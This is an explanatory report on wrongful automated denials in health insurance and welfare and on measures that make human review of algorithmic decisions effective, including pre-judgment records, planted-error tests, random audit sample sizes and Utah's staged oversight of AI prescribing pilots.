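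An initial denial of care after a hospital stay delayed the patient's move to that care by five to six days on average, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, nearly 80% of people who had received an answer to a prior authorization appeal had waited at least two weeks. Of everyone denied prior authorization, 28% said a health problem got worse as a result. Some people disputing a bill said their doctor's office or hospital had threatened to send it to debt collectors before the insurer answered.

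*States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* (Chatlani, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 29% of doctors said that delays over prior authorization had led to a serious event such as hospitalisation, permanent injury or death. The figure counts doctors, not patients, so it doesn't show how often such events happen, and the association campaigns against prior authorization.

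British claimants wait longer. The median PIP reconsideration took 79 days in January 2026, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. Claimants who then appealed joined a tribunal queue of 99,000 cases, according to Benefits and Work, which reports that 22,000 were cleared in a quarter. At that pace, clearing the queue would take more than a year even if no new cases arrived.

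### Why uncontested errors can pay

An insurer can profit from wrongful denials even if it loses every appeal. In 2018 traditional Medicare paid an average of $11,592 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $3,089 for a course of care at home, a difference of about $8,500. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 stays and pays for home care instead. Eighteen patients appeal, and the insurer spends $500 on paperwork for each appeal before approving the stay. It saves $697,000 on the other 82 stays and spends $9,000 on the appeals.

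To remove the profit, a regulator would have to fine the insurer about $38,000 for each reversed denial. If half the patients appealed, a fine of $8,000 would be enough.

The example leaves out some costs. A patient who goes home too early may return to hospital at the insurer's expense, and dissatisfied members may change plans. The example also does not assume that anyone plans wrongful denials. Managers have a strong reason to investigate a rule that approves too much care, because it raises costs, but less reason to investigate one that denies too much, because it lowers costs and may bring few complaints. A public agency makes no profit, but it still spends less when it wrongly withholds benefits, and Robodebt's managers could easily tolerate losing cases at the tribunal.

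Medicare Advantage insurers have another reason to reverse a denial at the first appeal. If they uphold it, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF explains that a ruling against the insurer at that stage lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals could therefore deny freely, reverse any denials that are appealed and protect its rating. The figures fit that strategy, but they would look much the same if insurers were honestly correcting mistakes after seeing better evidence.

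### Independent external review

External review takes the decision away from the insurer, which saves money by denying care. Most people with private insurance can request it after the insurer rejects their appeal, and the insurer must accept the result. But federal rules limit external review to disputes over medical necessity, and medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons marketplace insurers gave for denying in-network claims. An insurer that describes a denial as administrative may therefore avoid both external review and the state laws on review by clinicians.

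Marketplace patients took at least 5,881 cases to external review in 2024, only about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld on internal appeal. Out of 1,000 internal appeals, insurers reverse about 340 denials and uphold 660, and about 26 of those go to an outside reviewer.

Pennsylvania opened its own external review programme in January 2024, with an online form. Chatlani reports that the state overturned half of the 517 denials it reviewed in the first year. At that rate, 13 of the 26 patients in the example would win. If all 660 cases went to outside review automatically, as happens in Medicare Advantage, the same rate would give 330 reversals. The real number would probably be lower, because patients who persist now are likely to have stronger cases than those who give up.

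Automatic review may also encourage Medicare Advantage plans to examine first appeals more closely, as HHS OIG has suggested, according to KFF. This could help explain why these plans reverse more denials than Medicaid or marketplace plans.

### Appeals written with AI

Patients and doctors can now use AI to draft an appeal from medical records, plan documents and clinical guidelines. Some of these services are free and others charge, according to KFF. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that denies an MRI scan because the patient has not had an X-ray first. If a California regulator has overturned such a denial before, the software can reuse the regulator's wording. Insurers in the 2022 audit had also required an X-ray before an MRI.

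A good appeal also needs to answer the insurer's reasons for the denial. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* generates a letter requesting the claim file, which can include case notes and phone recordings. Some patients won after recordings showed that company staff had made errors in their cases. The insurer should supply the file within 30 days, but a patient who needs treatment sooner may have to appeal without it.

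These tools make it easier to understand and contest a denial, but they can't help someone who never learns of the decision. There seem to be no published figures on how many appeals they produce or how many of those succeed. If the tools raised the number of appeals in the earlier example from 120 to 300 per 1,000 denials, and 40% of the additional appeals succeeded, reversals would rise from 96 to 168 while the overturn rate would fall from 80% to 56%. An insurer could cite the lower rate as evidence that its decisions had improved, even though the rate fell because more people appealed.

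The extra letters would also give reviewers more appeals to decide. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, a reviewer who used to spend 30 minutes on each appeal would have 12. Clearer letters might save some time, but letters with invented facts or guidelines would take longer to check. An insurer could use software to sort the appeals, but patients would then depend on another automated step. Patients who upload their records also risk their privacy, because the privacy law HIPAA does not cover technology companies.

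More appeals would reduce the insurer's gain from wrongful denials but not eliminate it. If 50 of the 100 patients denied a nursing facility appealed and all 50 won, the insurer would still gain $400,000.

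## Which changes make human review more effective?

Few people appeal against wrong decisions, so catching errors depends largely on reviewers who check cases without waiting for a complaint. These reviewers may be unable to recognise an error (capability), have no reason to look for one (incentives), or find one that nobody has to correct (backing). Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. For example, training won't help a clerk who has 15 seconds per file, and more time won't help an official whose manager forbids overrides.

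The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of a human check. Two concern the technology, including the belief that software will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and software work together, including the beliefs that a recommendation does not affect a person's judgment and that reviewers have real authority to decide. The other three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want to protect the people affected.

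Designers can partly fix the handover problem in the software. The EDPS suggests that a benefits system should alert officials when a claimant's income records conflict with her declared income, so that they can spend their time on doubtful cases. But this works only when the software can detect that a case is doubtful, and in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the model's worst predictions looked just like its ordinary ones.

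The EDPS recommends many other measures to organisations and software designers, and calls for standard ways to assess whether oversight works. The evidence for these measures varies widely, and much of it comes from experiments that tested one measure at a time.

### Judging the case before seeing the software's answer

One remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's output. Green cites two experiments, one of them his own with Chen, in which prompts of this kind improved how people worked with an algorithm. The EDPS says some hospitals encourage radiologists to work this way, and recommends it for non-urgent tasks.

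The first judgment also leaves a record that auditors can use. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 refusals proposed by software. On her own reading she would approve care in 80 of these cases, but after seeing the software's answer she approves it in only 10. An auditor can pull the 70 files in which she changed her mind and check whether her first judgment or the software's answer was right. Without a record of her first judgment, the log would show only the 10 overrides, and the auditor couldn't tell which 70 files to check.

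The drawback is that the doctor has to assess every case from scratch, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. An insurer could reduce this extra work by requiring a first judgment in only a random tenth of cases. Requiring a first judgment could also encourage the opposite mistake of giving the AI too little weight. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues already did this, and a doctor who has put her judgment in writing may be even less willing to change her mind.

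A first judgment is worth little if the reviewer has nothing to base it on. Giving reviewers information that the software lacks is better supported by evidence than most remedies for lack of capability. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's estimate, and child-welfare screeners who heard the caller's allegations were less likely to follow wrong scores. A benefits office could have the reviewer phone the claimant before confirming a cut. The EDPS also wants organisations to give people an easy way to report errors, including anonymously. Extra information can also mislead reviewers, as when some bail judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address.

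Training can help reviewers decide what to do with that information. The EDPS recommends showing them real cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research in which experiencing such failures during training reduced automation bias. Reviewers should also learn which mistakes matter most, since a missed cancer does more harm than a second scan. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers who used a tool for predicting partner violence reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure what to do with them.

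Green accepts that training reduces automation bias but cites research showing that some bias remains. He also doubts that training can overcome a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the system is doing the job properly.

### When explanations increase agreement

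Reviewers do not always catch more errors when the software explains its answer. In a 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from an AI that was right in 16 of every 20 cases. Each participant saw only the AI's verdict in some rounds, and in others also saw its written reasoning, highlighted passages or both. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their accuracy. Trained tutors took about six seconds per case with the verdict alone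 and more than ten with written reasoning.

When the tutors saw only the AI's verdict, they caught 34% of its errors (*d*) and wrongly reversed about 21% of its correct answers (*f*, calculated from their overall accuracy). When they also saw its written reasoning, they caught 25% and wrongly reversed about 16%. The reasoning made them agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. With the reasoning, they judged about 73% of cases correctly, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

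The experiment used short, low-stakes tasks, and the participants had no information that the AI lacked, so explanations may work better elsewhere. The EDPS cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which explanations reduced overreliance, and people valued them most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and money was at stake. A good explanation probably has to make the answer easier to check, for instance by pointing to the payslip behind an income figure. Such an explanation can also help the claimant, who may see at once that the payslip belongs to someone else.

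### Time, tests and reasons

Reviewers also need a reason to check. In the earlier model, a reviewer approves without looking if checking takes more of her time than it is worth to her. Protected time changes this because she gains nothing by finishing early. If her employer sets aside half an hour for each file and gives her no more files when she finishes in two minutes, she gives up almost nothing by using the rest of the time to check.

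The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist for organisations that use AI, includes a "manageable caseload" for every reviewer. The evidence for giving reviewers more time is mostly indirect. Aviation research cited by the EDPS found that time pressure can worsen automation bias, and Spanish police officers who felt overworked raised VioGén's risk scores less often. Neither finding shows how many more errors reviewers would catch with more time.

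When time is limited, it seems sensible for reviewers to concentrate on selected cases. Faas and colleagues found that participants in their marking workshops felt better about concentrating on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge, than about checking every test. The workshops had only four groups of three people and did not measure whether this approach caught more errors.

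Planted errors give reviewers a stronger reason to look for mistakes. Security staff who watch X-ray screens already use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional dangerous items at unpredictable moments and immediately tells staff whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information, as an option.

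Planted errors make review more effective because someone is certain to notice when a reviewer misses one. In the earlier example, a half-hour check was worth only 0.1 hours to the reviewer because she had a 2% chance of getting caught if she missed an error. Suppose her employer plants errors in another 2% of files and requires 30 hours of retraining for each one she misses. This adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 hours to the value of checking, bringing it to 0.7 hours. That is more than the half hour the check takes, so she investigates.

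The tests also measure *d*. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 26% and 54%. The employer must also include files it knows to be correct, or she could get a perfect score by reversing every decision.

Offices should use invented people for these tests so that a missed error harms nobody. A more serious problem is that an agency can plant only errors it recognises. Robodebt's managers would not have planted an averaged debt as a mistake, because department policy allowed averaging. Obvious planted errors would also make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. The EDPS says the X-ray system keeps staff alert, but a gun in a bag is easier to recognise than a home care budget that is a third too low.

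Having to explain overrides but not acceptances discourages reviewers from overriding results, as it did in Polish job centres and may do at the Home Office. Requiring reasons for acceptances as well would remove that bias, but it would take time. A reviewer who accepts 950 of 1,000 results and spends five minutes explaining each acceptance needs 79 hours, and she may soon start copying phrases from one explanation to the next. Requiring reasons for only a random tenth of acceptances, chosen after she has decided, would take about eight hours. Because she wouldn't know which acceptances she would have to explain, she would still have a reason to look at them all.

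There seems to be no experiment on equal duties of this kind. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides with reasons, and to log what reviewers considered in making their final decision. Green lists written justification and supervisors' approval of overrides among existing practices that researchers should evaluate.

The case for separating pay from denial rates also rests on indirect evidence. In the European Commission's experiment with human resources and banking staff, employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were stated or only implied. If implied interests can influence reviewers this way, removing a bonus for refusals will not change much while managers still praise low spending. A regulator would also have to examine staff targets and dismissals, much as the judge in the *Lokken* case ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it manages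 its reviewers.

### Second reviewers and the freedom to disagree

Reviewers need at least the formal authority to reverse a decision, but managers can informally stop them from using it. According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland discouraged or even forbade changes to unemployed people's profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. The ICO recommends making reviewers independent, giving them influence over senior decisions, and writing this into reporting lines and job descriptions. Reviewers can then at least cite these documents when a manager objects.

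The EDPS goes further by adopting Laux's (2023) proposal for "institutionalised distrust". It assumes that reviewers can be mistaken, biased or self-interested and guards against this, for instance by rotating reviewers, sharing decisions among several people and publishing tests of how well oversight works. Laux concedes that this would not make AI systems risk-free. The EDPS adds that the approach may fail where an organisation's norms are biased, since new reviewers would learn the same norms.

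Adding a second reviewer can help or harm, depending on how the office combines the two opinions. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct decisions, is joined by a colleague who has the same record and judges independently. The software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
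| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, either can reverse | 32 | 38 | 56 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to reverse | 8 | Under 1 | 42 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before reversing a decision leaves the fewest errors overall, but it lets through 42 of the software's original 50 errors. If those errors are people wrongly refused care, and a wrongful reversal only means funding a few unnecessary hours of care, letting either reviewer reverse is better. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers do not tend to miss the same errors. For fast-moving and safety-critical work, the EDPS prefers parallel review, in which neither reviewer knows the other's opinion, because a second reviewer who sees the first decision may defer to it.

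Reviewers will not use their authority if they expect to suffer for it. The EDPS recommends that after a failure, organisations investigate the whole system, including the design of alerts and the pressure on staff, before blaming the reviewer. The evidence that protecting objectors works is mixed and comes from case histories, not experiments. Protection might have brought more Robodebt warnings into the open, but several officials did warn their superiors, without effect, so someone with the power to stop the system also has to be obliged to answer such warnings.

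### How many errors a sample can find

Random audits do not depend on a reviewer's courage or a claimant's persistence. An auditor draws files at random, including ones nobody has complained about, and works out the correct result. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains no error at all is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a 1% error rate, 50 files will miss every error about 60% of the time.

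| Files checked | Chance of finding no error if 1% are wrong | Chance of finding no error if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 4.9% | Less than 0.1% |

An agency that finds no errors in 50 files can rule out an error rate above about 6%, but not a rate of 1%. In a system that makes a million decisions a year, a 1% error rate means 10,000 wrong decisions. The size of the sample matters far more than its share of all decisions, so an auditor learns about as much from 300 files whether the system made 10,000 decisions or a million.

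The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the files she checks. If she catches only 40% of errors and the true error rate is 1%, she will find errors in only 0.4% of files on average, and she has about an 82% chance of finding none in a sample of 50. She would need to check nearly 750 files, instead of 300, to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one error.

Errors may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose 5% of claimants are self-employed and the software gets 10% of their cases wrong, but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is about 1%, so a random sample of 50 files will again probably contain no errors. If the auditor instead draws all 50 files from self-employed claimants, she has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the software's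 output is uncertain.

It also warns that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm, and does not by itself help people whose files were not sampled. A duty of systemic correction would help them, because an agency that traced one error to its software would have to look for all the others. For example, the insurer whose software picked a wrong tax number might have had to correct 164 claims instead of one.

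No trial has compared agencies with and without such a duty, but the arithmetic strongly supports it. The duty needs a trigger that managers cannot dispute afterwards. The ICO expects organisations to document an acceptable error rate in advance, and suggests moving to manual review when a system falls below its standard. For example, an agency might promise to suspend the software if an audit of 300 files finds more than five errors.

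### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has combined several of these measures in its test of an AI that prescribes acne treatment. Adults using Nolla Health's app fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan within 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description of the three stages.

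In the first stage, which lasts at least four weeks and covers the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review each prescription, and both must approve it before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which lasts at least eight weeks and covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a person. (Becker's described the sample as weekly.) To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

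The first stage is well designed for catching errors, because either doctor can block a prescription and a false alarm does little more than delay the patient's treatment. It is less suited to measuring how often the AI is wrong, because the doctors review a prescription the AI has already written and may agree with it more readily than if they had first written their own. A hundred patients is also a small sample. If the doctors' true rate of agreement were only 92%, the AI would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95%. If none of the hundred patients had a serious adverse event, that would be compatible with a true rate as high as 3%. The same result in 500 patients would be compatible with a rate as high as about 0.6%.

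How well the third stage works depends on how many people use the app. If the AI issues 500 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong, a monthly sample of 50 has a 60% chance of missing all five errors. After six months the doctors would have checked 300 prescriptions and would almost certainly have found an error, but by then about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Reviewing every reported side effect should shorten that delay for drugs that irritate the skin. It would not reveal a patient whose rash was not acne and who gave up on the treatment without reporting a side effect.

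That level of risk is probably acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but it would not be for heart drugs. Anyone who copies the design should first decide how rare an error has to be and then work out the sample size, since 10% has no special meaning.

The state also put some pressure on the company. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI. It can share de-identified patient data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state's new medical pilots include outside evaluators. Their independence matters because a company has an interest in high agreement figures.

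Utah was less careful about consulting doctors before an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. But doctors did have to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then random samples of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Checking each class separately is a good idea, because a fault affecting one kind of drug could otherwise go unnoticed among hundreds of correct renewals.

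The board urged the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that medical professionals must review such proposals before they start, News From The States reported. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a "controlled test" and that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This addressed the immediate safety concern but not the board's main complaint. The board had the medical knowledge to question the design, but nobody had been required to consult it.

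Utah may write some of these rules into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language the state posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Only the first stage of the acne pilot could meet that definition. The draft would still allow systems without such review, but it puts them in a separate category, so a company could not present a monthly sample as a doctor's review of each case.

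### Green's test before adoption

In Utah, much of the evidence about oversight comes from patients already using the system. Green wants government agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, places the burden of proof on the agency and has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by police, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how far independent tests support the algorithm. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs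 a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In cases between these two, people should keep deciding unless evidence shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency must also show that its planned form of oversight works. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on ordinary people to learn where they go wrong and what helps, then testing the best arrangement on the professionals who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required testing oversight in advance.

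The second stage is democratic approval. For local government, Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants new surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's consent. For state and federal agencies, he proposes extending the existing duty to publish proposed rules and respond to comments. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before an organisation introduces a system.

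Agencies can object to the cost and delay of experiments. An experiment is affordable when a system makes many decisions, since $500,000 spread over 100,000 decisions a year is $5 per decision in the first year. Smaller agencies would have to share experiments, and Green would require them only above a certain level of risk.

Delay is a more serious objection, because good software prevents errors. Suppose a test takes six months, and the software would reduce the error rate on those 100,000 decisions a year from 10% to 7%. Waiting then causes 1,500 avoidable wrong decisions. But if the software would have raised the error rate to 13%, the test prevents 3,000 wrong decisions for every year the software would otherwise have been used. If both outcomes are equally likely, the test is worth the wait as long as bad software would have stayed in use for more than six months, and Robodebt lasted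 more than four years.

Critics can also say that nobody demands such proof of human officials, who may be biased and inconsistent. Green's test partly addresses this objection, because an agency cannot show that an algorithm improves human decisions without measuring how good those decisions are now. He adds that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping the existing process unchanged. Still, his burden of proof favours that process, even if it is terrible. Under a fairer version, the agency would test officials with the same planted errors and random audits as the software, and publish both sets of results.

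A democratic vote doesn't guarantee a good system either. Voters may support a harsh system if it affects only people on benefits, and elected representatives can approve a bad one because officials misled them, as happened when ministers approved Robodebt. Green's procedure would at least require the agency to publish its case for the system before the vote, so that a welfare lawyer or a statistician could challenge it.
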